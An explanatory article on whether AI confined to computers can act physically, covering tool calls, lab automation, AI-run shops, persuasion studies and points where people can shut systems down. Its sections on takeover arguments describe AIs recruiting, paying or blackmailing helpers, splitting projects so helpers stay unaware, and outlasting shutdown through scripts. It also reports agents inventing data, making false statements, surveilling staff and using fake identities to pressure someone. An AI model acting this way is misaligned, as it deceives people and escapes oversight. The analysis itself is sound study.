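# Can an AI confined to computers act on the physical world, and can it be stopped by switching off its hardware?

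## How does an AI's output become a movement in the world?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT or Claude is software that produces text, images or sound. It runs on computer chips, usually in a building its users never see, and it has no hands. Many people conclude from this that it can't do physical harm, and that somebody could unplug it if it misbehaved. Whether either conclusion is right depends on how computers are connected to the things around them. These connections are ordinary engineering, and an electric heater with a thermometer shows how they work.

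### What an AI system consists of

The core of the system is the model, the trained program that turns an input such as text or images into an output. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the examples and goals its developers set. The weights are stored in a file that people can copy, send or delete like any other, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Qwen-3 14B, which the Chinese company Alibaba offers for download, has about 14 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file takes up about 28 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

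A model's weights are stored in a file, which does nothing until an operator loads it into the memory of chips that can do very many multiplications at once. The user's text goes in as numbers, which the chips combine with the weights to produce the next word or piece of a word. The chips then repeat the calculation with that piece added to the input. Running a trained model to do work is called serving. Companies serve their large models from data centers, which are buildings or campuses of computers with their own power supply, cooling and network connections. Smaller models need far less equipment. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) ran models from Meta's LLaMA family on a single gaming graphics card.

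A model's text output can lead to physical action through tool calls. A tool call is a structured message, such as a command to a device, that other software carries out. The model only produces the message. The surrounding software recognizes its format, executes it and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent is a model run in a loop like this, in which it chooses actions, sees their results and continues toward a goal.

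### Holding a sample at 37 °C

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to keep a sample of cells at 37 °C in a small box with a heater, a fan and a thermometer.

The agent first needs a list of what it can do. One common format for such lists is the Model Context Protocol, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a small program called a tool server publishes each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The box might have two tools, one that reads the temperature and one that sets the heater to a number between 0 (off) and 1 (full power). The surrounding software puts this list into the model's input, together with the researcher's request.

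The model first outputs a call to the thermometer, and the reading, 24.8 °C, comes back as text. It then outputs the name of the heater tool and the value 0.6. The AI contributes only this line or two of text to the heating.

Software now checks the line. The protocol requires tool servers to validate every input, control who has access and limit how often they can be called. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call. If the model had written 6 where it meant 0.6, the server would send back an error message, also as text, and the model could correct the call.

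A valid command goes on to the driver, the software that translates between a computer and a particular piece of hardware. The driver turns 0.6 into a signal, perhaps a few bytes down a cable, and a circuit board in the box switches the heater on for 60 percent of the time. Heaters, motors, valves and pumps are all actuators, the engineering term for parts that turn a signal into a physical change. The steps from the driver to the heater involve no AI.

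As the box warms up, the thermometer's electrical signal changes. The board converts the signal into a number, and the driver and the tool server pass the number back. The model's input now contains the line "31.4 °C", and its next output lowers the heater to 0.3 so that the box does not overshoot. A minute later, the model receives another reading and adjusts the heater again.

A mechanical thermostat does the same job without any AI, but an AI agent is more general, because the same model can operate a pump or a robot arm when given a different list of tools. Anthropic is trying to make it routine to connect agents to new devices. Its *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a common driver with simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature", and a reference file that gives an agent each device's functions and safety limits. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes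 first move into physical AI with universal standard*, dates the release to August 27, 2026. The standard covers any device with a programmable interface, and laboratories have begun to try it.

Researchers have run experiments very close to the heater example. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), Rasheed, Ravik and San let GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, set the heater and fan of a real miniature greenhouse with a live plant inside. The model followed the target temperature reasonably well even without past data or a simulator. Vyas and Mercangöz gave the older GPT-3.5 control of two real heaters on a laboratory bench, one of them with a fan blowing on it to imitate a fault. GPT-3.5's average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a conventional controller. Both models are several generations out of date, so the results are better read as a lower bound on what current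 models can do with a heater.

### What can go wrong at each link

The model's output may get the physics wrong. Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, tested five models on a simulated box much like the greenhouse, with one decision a minute for about six hours. They describe the box with an equation:

dT/dt = H/(ρVC) − F(T − T₀)/V

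T is the temperature inside, T₀ the temperature of the room, H the heater's power and F the flow of air through the fan. V is the volume of the box, and ρ and C are the density and heat capacity of air. The first term is the warming from the heater. The second is the exchange of air with the room, which can only pull the box toward room temperature, so a fan cannot warm a box that is warmer than the room. Yet when the researchers prompted Mistral 7B, a mid-sized model, to prioritize low heater use over accuracy, it nearly stopped heating and tried to regulate the temperature with the fan. Its average error rose from under 1 °C to 6.5 °C. The smallest model, Gemma-3 1B, sometimes produced the explanation that the fan heats the box, although its instructions stated the opposite. Qwen-3 14B had an average error of about 0.1 °C under the same low-heating instruction, so such basic errors look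 like a weakness of small models.

An invented value is harder to catch. In one of the greenhouse runs, GPT-4o had to raise the temperature from 28.4 to 31.0 °C, guided by records of an earlier experiment. The database query for those records failed, but the model still set the heater to 0.75 and switched the fan on, citing "historical data" that it had never received. Both settings were within the allowed range, so a range check would have accepted them. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a quick look at the retrieved evidence and the model's stated reasons exposes the failure, but this requires someone to check them.

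How much a check protects also depends on what happens after it rejects a proposal. On the bench with two heaters, one check tested whether a proposed setting would bring the average temperature closer to the target, and another tested whether the power lay between 0 and 0.3 watts. A rejected proposal went back to the model for another attempt. After a fixed number of attempts, the software applied the best setting available. The general design that Vyas and Mercangöz propose is more careful, because a cautious fallback program or a human operator takes over when the attempts run out. There is one small test of the new hardware standard, using six faults that the testers chose themselves. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University induced the faults, and the software blocked all six before any hardware moved, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine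 connections*.

An AI's control over a device also depends on the connection between them. GPT-3.5 ran in OpenAI's cloud while the heaters were on the bench, and each decision took 34 seconds on average and 73 at worst. The heaters kept running on the previous command in the meantime, so the temperature behind each answer was out of date by the time the answer arrived. This led to more rejected proposals and still longer delays. If the connection breaks, a heater set to 0.6 stays at 0.6 unless the device has a timer that cuts the power when commands stop coming.

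A thermometer measures its own temperature, which may differ from the sample's. When Østensen and colleagues first put the rated power of the heater and fan into their equation, the predictions were wrong because the equation assumes evenly mixed air, and the real air was hottest near the heater. They had to estimate new values from measurements. An agent that holds the thermometer at exactly 37 °C may be keeping a sample in the far corner a few degrees cooler. If the thermometer slips out of the box onto the bench, it will read room temperature however hot the box gets, and an agent relying on that reading will keep the heater on full.

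An AI can misinterpret a correct reading. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude was running a protein test in which some samples foamed. The foam caused errors, which Claude treated as a software fault. Digital Trends reports that it kept retrying the same command until people explained that the problem was physical. Anthropic gives the case as an example of why the system still needs expert oversight, because a model that learns about the world through text and images has limited physical reasoning.

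### Why the model needs no body

In all of these cases, the equipment was already on the bench. The model needed a device that accepts commands and some way to see the result. Without a thermometer, an agent can still switch a heater on, but its estimate of the heater's effect gets less accurate by the second. When Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's own temperature predictions with the solution of the heater's equations, the prediction was 0.1 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds.

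A person can take the device's place. An agent with an email account can ask a technician to set the incubator to 37 °C and send back a photograph of the display. As before, text goes out, something physical happens, and a description or picture of the result returns. This is slower, and the technician may refuse or ask why. But a person can operate equipment with no programmable interface, which the hardware standard does not yet cover, and can handle problems like the foaming samples, where no command would have helped.

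### Where people can intervene

People can physically break the chain at the computer that runs the model, the connection, or the machine at the far end, and each break has a different effect. In the two-heater experiment, these three places were a data center, the internet and a laboratory bench in London.

Stopping the computer prevents new commands but does not undo the last one, as the heaters that kept running between decisions show. Nor does it stop programs that the agent has already written and left on other computers. The hardware standard encourages agents to write such programs, because a model is too slow to reason about every step of a fast process. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, watched through a camera how the beam moved, and then wrote a script that aligned the laser in a single command without further reasoning. A script like that running on a laboratory computer can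 continue after the model has stopped. Stopping the computer may also take more than unplugging it, since data centers have backup power to keep them running.

Cutting the connection between a model and a device closes one path to the physical world but leaves the model running. That is enough to stop an agent from acting on the physical world if all it can control is a single heater. An agent that also has an email account or a second route onto the network loses only the heater and can still act through those. When the model runs on a graphics card in the same room as the machine it controls, the connection is just a short cable, but the computer is also easy to reach.

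At the machine, a person can pull the heater's plug, or a thermal fuse can open when the box gets too hot. This works whatever the model outputs and wherever it runs. It is the most dependable of the three cuts for that one machine, but it protects nothing else. Someone must be there to pull the plug or must have fitted the fuse beforehand.

### Some effect, and large effects against resistance

An AI system can cause a physical effect, as GPT-3.5 did when it warmed two heaters. A much stronger claim is that an AI system could cause large effects even when people resist, for example by keeping machines running when their owners want to stop them, or by doing widespread damage while others try to prevent it. People arguing about AI often shift from one claim to the other without distinguishing them.

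The heater experiments support only the modest claim, because everyone involved was helping. The researchers wired up the hardware, wrote the list of tools, explained to the model what a heater does and designed the checks that caught its errors. Any of them could have ended the run by unplugging the equipment. To have large effects against opposition, a system would have to reach many machines or many willing people, keep its access while others tried to take it away, and depend on computers that its opponents could not or would not shut down. Each of these conditions is a separate factual question, and the heater experiments provide no evidence that a system could meet any of them.

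It is also a mistake to reason in the other direction, that an AI cannot hurt people because it could never overpower them. Plenty of physical harm meets no resistance. If an incubator overheats at two in the morning, the samples are ruined because nobody is in the room, whether the cause is an invented number or a thermometer left on the bench.

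## Why might an AI without a body still get physical things done?

Writers who argue that an AI's lack of a body hardly matters have more than heaters in mind. Their argument covers people as well as machines, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system's outputs can reach people and devices.
2. Some of these people and devices will act on the outputs.
3. The system can learn the result and adjust its next outputs.
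4. Having no body is therefore only a weak limit on an AI's physical effects.

All three premises held on a small scale when GPT-3.5 warmed two heaters. It is safe to conclude that an AI can cause some physical effect, but much less safe to conclude that it can cause large effects against resistance. The argument also doesn't address whether an AI would ever pursue a harmful goal, only what it could do if it had one.

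### The main versions of the argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited AI systems far more intelligent than people with "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarizes these powers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Such a system could do research on better AI, hack into software around the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, plan better than its opponents, and develop weapons. Almost all of this is work with information, and only the weapons would need someone or something to build them.

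Karnofsky's own version does not require superintelligence. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so its owner could then run many copies on the same computers. Using figures from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies could run for about a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He then asks the reader to picture a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large population of AIs without bodies for the same reason. Such AIs could earn money by trading, operate equipment remotely, and recruit human allies.

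The figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. It depends on assumptions from 2022 about a system that Karnofsky placed around 2036. The comparison with another planet also leaves out the fact that the AIs would run on people's computers on Earth. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't find this very reassuring.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, make a similar argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, they say an AI could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or by asking. They compare this to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also mention that hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because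 of text written by a language model, though the model wasn't trying to gather a crowd. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, many of its users demanded it back.

The prison comparison shows that giving orders can be enough, but a crime boss usually builds his organization before he goes to prison. His associates know him and have reason to fear him. An AI that contacts a stranger has neither advantage, although it can contact thousands of strangers at once. The parade shows that a text can bring hundreds of people to a street. But going to a parade takes little effort and is usually fun, so few people had reason to check. No AI watched the crowd arrive or gave it something to do, so the case supports premise 2 for an easy request but isn't evidence for or against premise 3.

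Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. This suggestion assumes a great deal about what the AI could design for them to make.

### Agents that hire and pay people

Since 2025, companies have let AI agents run small businesses with real money. This is a more direct test than an analogy of whether an AI can get physical things done through people. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that an agent called Claudius ran in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent a web browser, customer records and better information about its stock. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and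 London.

People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and because Claudius could not pay for anything itself, a person checked every purchase. Claudius tried to hire someone only once. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It backed down when another employee pointed out that the offer was below California's minimum wage and that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone.

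Andon Labs, the startup that built the equipment for Project Vend, has since given agents much more freedom. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural.

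Luna also hired people through ordinary online marketplaces. According to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, it found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, and paid them when they finished. A contractor built the furniture and put up shelves. Luna then advertised for staff, held phone interviews and chose two employees. Moneywise reports that one of them was wary at first because of AI scams but took the job anyway. The painters are a particularly clear example of the argument's first two premises, because Luna needed only a phone call and a normal payment to get strangers to change a building.

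Premise 3 held up less well. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras, photographs, email and the phone. It has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up each time. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the clerk as saying, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He also calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off.

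In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, but only after people prompted it. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept giving warnings and arranging extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

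Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. A barista told reporters he was hired after a 30-minute interview with the AI. He says the pay is good, but Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests, and regularly asks him to buy things with his own money, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* Mona also ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas now keep a shelf of Mona's odd purchases, called the "Hall of Shame".

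In all three businesses, the agents spent someone else's money. Luna's shop lost $13,000 in its first month, and by September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that Mona's café sold more than $5,700 worth of goods after opening but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Agents in this position can hire people only while their owners are willing to pay. An AI acting against its owners would need its own income, and these businesses provide no evidence for Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs could earn it by trading.

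Hiring strangers also exposes an agent to manipulation. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a version of Claudius to give away its whole stock. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, but this did little to solve the problem. The manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic says the two shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model.

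Newer agents are harder to fool in some ways. In 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested an Andon Labs agent by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. One sent it a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff, and the agent rejected it. But the agent also lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Petersson explained that it handles a single task very well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Labs has announced a platform, Pion, on which other people can hand their businesses to agents with email, phone and banking access, so evidence from a wider range of businesses may follow.

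### Persuasion without payment

An AI that cannot pay people may still be able to talk them into helping. The most thorough test of this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, without knowing which, and rated it again.

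The AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average, even after coaching from the AI that had beaten them.

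Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, so a dishonest AI would have lost little by making things up, at least in a conversation of this length.

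Someone whose opinion has changed may still not act on it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the AI group had 1,528 people and the canvassers' group had 1,019.

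When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, the effects had faded. Those from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on what they gave. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less when an AI needs someone to plug in a cable, which takes a minute, than when it needs a workforce to keep a factory running for years. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep people persuaded that long.

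The stakes were also very low. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out that people often give to charity anyway, so an earlier test of this kind provided little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The donation experiment does not contradict that prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus does the giver almost no harm. The participants had also signed up for paid conversations with strangers, whereas an AI seeking help would first have to get people to read its messages.

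### Where the sceptics disagree

Hardly anyone disputes that an AI's outputs can reach people. The disagreement is mostly about premise 2, particularly the word "some". One paid painter is enough to make the premise true. But to support the claim that an AI could have large effects despite resistance, the premise would have to mean that enough people would do enough unusual work, and continue after others had noticed and objected. The shops and the persuasion experiments support only the weaker reading.

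One reason to doubt the larger claim is that physical work is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, because people and organizations take time to adopt a technology even after it works. In the café, a barista still makes every cup, and Petersson jokes that he has yet to find a coffee maker that software can control. RetailWire reports that he and his co-founder expect AI to replace the managers of manual workers before the workers themselves, because robotics lags behind. Karnofsky's response is that many copies of an AI could work at once. Twenty-five journalists may overwhelm one agent, but a company with a million copies could give each journalist a separate one. This would remove the bottleneck in management but would not supply more painters, and each additional copy planning a building would increase demand for workers, materials and money.

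People also question odd requests. The clerk ignores instructions that make no sense to him, and the baristas explained to Mona why the eggs would explode. In a test by AISI, an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. But an AI may need only a few people to agree. Suppose an agent asks 10,000 people for a strange favor and one in a hundred says yes. It gains 100 helpers, but 9,900 others have seen the request, and any of them can warn someone. Asking widely therefore works best for an AI that does not need secrecy. A more careful AI could divide its project into ordinary jobs, so that the painter never learns what the building is for. That would avoid most suspicion, but someone would still have to pay for the jobs and coordinate them, and coordination in the two shops was poor.

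Laws and institutions also limit what any single actor can do. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Andon Labs signed the lease, legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, and approves large purchases. Petersson told reporters that the company would have intervened if Mona had offered the barista a bad salary. Swedish labor inspectors examined the café and passed it, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records the San Francisco shop as an AI incident because of Luna's false statements and its surveillance of staff.

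Karnofsky replies that human allies could rent property and servers in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognize the danger. Andon Labs does openly what he imagines an ally doing in secret, and the arrangement works. Legal requirements of this kind are therefore a serious obstacle for an AI with no human partner and a much smaller one for an AI that has one, although that AI then depends on a person who can cancel the lease or stop the card. Other companies and governments will have AI systems to use against a hostile one, but Karnofsky thinks this would be little help if the AIs coordinated with each other. There is no evidence on this from the shops or conversations.

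The last objection applies to premise 3. In a review of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputed that great intelligence would make an AI almost all-powerful. One reason to doubt this claim is that learning about the world takes experiments, and many experiments have a fixed speed. If a cell culture needs three days to grow, even a brilliant planner has to wait three days. Running a hundred cultures at once would produce more results, but they would still take three days.

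Yudkowsky and Soares point to robot training as a partial answer. Developers now train the AI systems that control robots in simulations that run much faster than real time, so a lot of trial and error can happen inside a computer. How much time this saves depends on how well people already understand what they are simulating. Even when simulating a small heated box, researchers had to use measurements to correct the equation.

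## Can AI agents run laboratory equipment?

AI agents now run some of the experiments that cannot be simulated accurately and so have to happen in a laboratory. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and automated equipment carries them out. The idea is older than language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review article, traces it to Adam, a 2004 robot system that formed hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them itself. Scientists later confirmed its conclusions by hand. In Coscientist, a 2023 system, GPT-4 broke a chemistry goal into steps, looked up the hardware's documentation and sent commands to laboratory machines, according to *AutoLabs*, a paper on a similar later system.

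### From a typed request to a result

AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the most ambitious of the recent systems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe a simple job it did in an early version. A user typed a request for a test that makes a sample glow if it contains a certain DNA sequence. The user wanted a brightness reading every five minutes and a positive result for any sample above 3,000 units. The work went through five stages:

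1. Plan. An agent wrote a three-step procedure: mix the sample with the reagents, keep it warm, and measure the glow.
2. Translate. Another agent turned each step into commands for particular devices. "Keep it warm" became an instruction for a robot arm to cap the tube and carry it to a thermal cycler, a machine that heats and cools samples, followed by commands to go to 39 °C and run for five minutes.
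3. Execute. Software sent the commands to the devices in order.
4. Measure. The brightness readings came back as numbers.
5. Revise. The planning agent compared the readings with the request and decided whether to stop or try again.

Five of the eight samples were positive, and a test by hand gave the same answers.

That job needed only one pass, but the agents revised their procedure when a user asked for DNA strands built letter by letter, with the highest possible yield and then in the shortest possible time. Over several rounds, they switched to a different washing solution and raised the concentrations of some reagents, and the yield of each added letter rose from 93.0 to 98.0 percent. When they shortened the reaction time, the yield fell to 97.8 percent, and they stopped there.

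### Incompatible instruments

For most laboratories, the translation stage has been the obstacle. Each manufacturer's instruments come with their own software and commands. One microscopy setup at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia needed seven vendor programs with no shared interface. At Carnegie Mellon, the equipment for a single type of experiment was spread over three computers that could not exchange data directly. Specialists have to write connecting software for each combination of instruments, which Anthropic says typically takes weeks or months. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes an agent that researchers there built because setting up one experiment on even a single laboratory robot took so long.

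The Model Hardware Standard replaces these one-off connections with a common driver, which also gives any agent using a device the facts that users have recorded about it. This helps because much of what an operator needs to know about a machine is in a paper manual or in somebody's head. A robot arm's weight, for example, affects how to move it safely but may not appear anywhere in the arm's software. Users can record such facts in ordinary language, either by writing them down themselves or by answering an agent's questions.

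Anthropic says this cuts the connecting work to hours or minutes. The Carnegie Mellon group ran its experiments about three times faster than before. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3 percent of the time without human help. Anthropic chose the partners who reported these results and published the results itself. When it announced them, it had not yet opened the standard for anyone to check.

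AutoDNA provides separate evidence that describing the instruments matters. Wu and colleagues had an agent write the code for the DNA test with and without a description of each device's functions. Without the descriptions, it produced only vague commands such as "mix" and "incubate", which no machine could run. With them, it produced working code and added a command to close the tubes before heating, which the plan had not mentioned. It also noticed that its draft had left out a transfer of liquid, without which the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

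"Running" a laboratory can mean making every decision during an experiment or writing a program beforehand. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the agent's job in all four pilot projects published with the new standard was to write a fixed script that then runs without it. Any event the script doesn't cover will go unhandled unless something calls the agent back.

### AutoDNA's 11,382 operations

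"An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations", which describes AutoDNA, appeared in *Nature* on November 4, 2026. The system divides its work among several agents built on language models. The 2025 version had six. A planner designed the procedure with help from an agent that searched the scientific literature and another that tracked which reagents were in stock. A programming agent wrote the code, and an execution agent ran it, kept track of which instruments were free and checked the output. If the results were poor, the sixth agent suggested reasons. The published version has the same stages, from literature search to repeated improvement, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*.

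This division is useful when several experiments compete for equipment. In one test of the early version, an experiment needed a heater that another was already using. The execution agent reported the conflict, and the programming agent rewrote its code to use the thermal cycler, which can also hold a steady temperature. Three users' requests took 304 minutes this way, compared with 473 minutes when run one after another. For the *Nature* version, the researchers report a 3.2-fold speedup when several procedures run at once. According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), they also report that the system matched the yields of expert-optimized DNA synthesis and identified a cancer mutation that doctors had found in a patient sample.

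The longest job was storing data in DNA. AutoDNA converted a short quotation into DNA sequences, built the strands, stored them, read them back with a sequencing machine and decoded the text. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the whole cycle took 11,382 device operations on more than 20 types of instrument, and that the text came back without errors. In the 2025 version, a similar run took 162.9 hours to write and read 46 bytes.

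The number of operations is more impressive than the amount of data, because small failure rates add up over a long sequence. Suppose that every operation succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that a single failure ruins the run. The chance of finishing is then p multiplied by itself 11,382 times:

P(finish) = p^11,382

For an even chance of finishing, p must be about 0.99994, which means roughly one failure in 16,400 operations. With a success rate of 99.9 percent, about 11 operations would fail in an average run, and only one run in 88,000 would finish.

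A real laboratory can recover from some failures that this formula treats as final. A failed movement can often be repeated, each DNA strand exists in many copies, and in the 2025 version each strand carried an extra letter for correcting errors. If each operation worked 99.9 percent of the time, a laboratory would have an even chance of finishing if it caught and repaired about 94 percent of its failures. So AutoDNA's result must have come from some mixture of very reliable hardware and successful recovery. We can't infer from one completed run how often such runs fail.

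People still restocked the reagents and consumables and maintained the instruments. They had also built a room in which robot arms and pipettes could move a sample between any two machines. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University who did not work on the project, called its autonomy remarkable. 中村 is more cautious, noting that AutoDNA can run particular experiments in a facility people have prepared for them, which is far from being able to do any kind of research. Both assessments seem right. Restocking is a small share of the work, but the other operations stop without it.

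### GPT-5 and a laboratory in Boston

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had the model GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to make a protein (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They used cell-free protein synthesis, which relies on the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory made and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. In six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous best reported cost of $698.

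GPT-5 had much less control over the machines than AutoDNA's agents have. It filled in plate designs in a fixed format, and a checking program rejected any that broke rules about volumes, layout or available reagents. Ginkgo's software then turned the accepted designs into device commands. But the model did not need a laboratory of its own, because it ran on OpenAI's side and exchanged files with Ginkgo, which owned the equipment. In principle, any agent with an account at such a remote-access laboratory, and the money to pay for it, could do the same.

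Staff did more than load the machines. GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures gave very different results, with a spread of over 40 percent on some plates. Staff changed the reagent solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, which reduced the typical spread to 17 percent. Halfway through, they improved the DNA template and the bacterial extract, gave GPT-5 internet access, and showed it the paper with the previous best recipe. They also bought many of the extra ingredients it suggested, although most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale.

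The 40 percent figure is therefore the joint result of people and machines, and we can't determine from the experiment how much GPT-5 contributed. It also comes from retests in small tubes, which staff filled by hand and which usually give higher yields than plates. The two recipes were not tested side by side, so the earlier one's cost is taken from its own publication. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the earlier record, nonetheless called the work "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

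An agent with tens of thousands of tests available can make many poor choices and still succeed. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested how well an agent chooses when measurements are scarce in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026). They gave Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, the task of finding the best of 28 small dye-making reactions on a plate. The team had already measured all 28, and the agent requested the stored results one at a time. It typically reached the best reaction at about its seventh request, while a random order would take 14.5 on average. When allowed eight or more requests, it identified the best reaction every time. When allowed 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best reaction at request 21.

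Random choice is a weak baseline, and Liu and colleagues note that standard statistical methods might do as well as the agent. Their test covered one plate, with at most three runs for each limit. Still, the agent was clearly using chemistry to choose, and it took less time than the instrument did.

### Breakdowns and false results

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots make and test new materials through the night. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container stops the work, and the robots can't always restart it themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). At first, the robots could not switch on one of the machines until researchers attached a fake finger to it.

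A halt is easy to notice, but equipment can also appear to work while returning a wrong result. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists silent failures, contamination, mixed-up samples and instruments that drift over time among the problems in biology. An agent that trusts a wrong result will plan its next experiment around a mistake. Agents can catch some of these errors. When the Toronto agent ran the dye experiment on the real instrument, it flagged two samples as probable failed transfers and a third as a poor measurement, and chemists agreed with its failure assignments. But neither of the two failed samples ever gave usable data, and the agent could not go to the bench to find out why.

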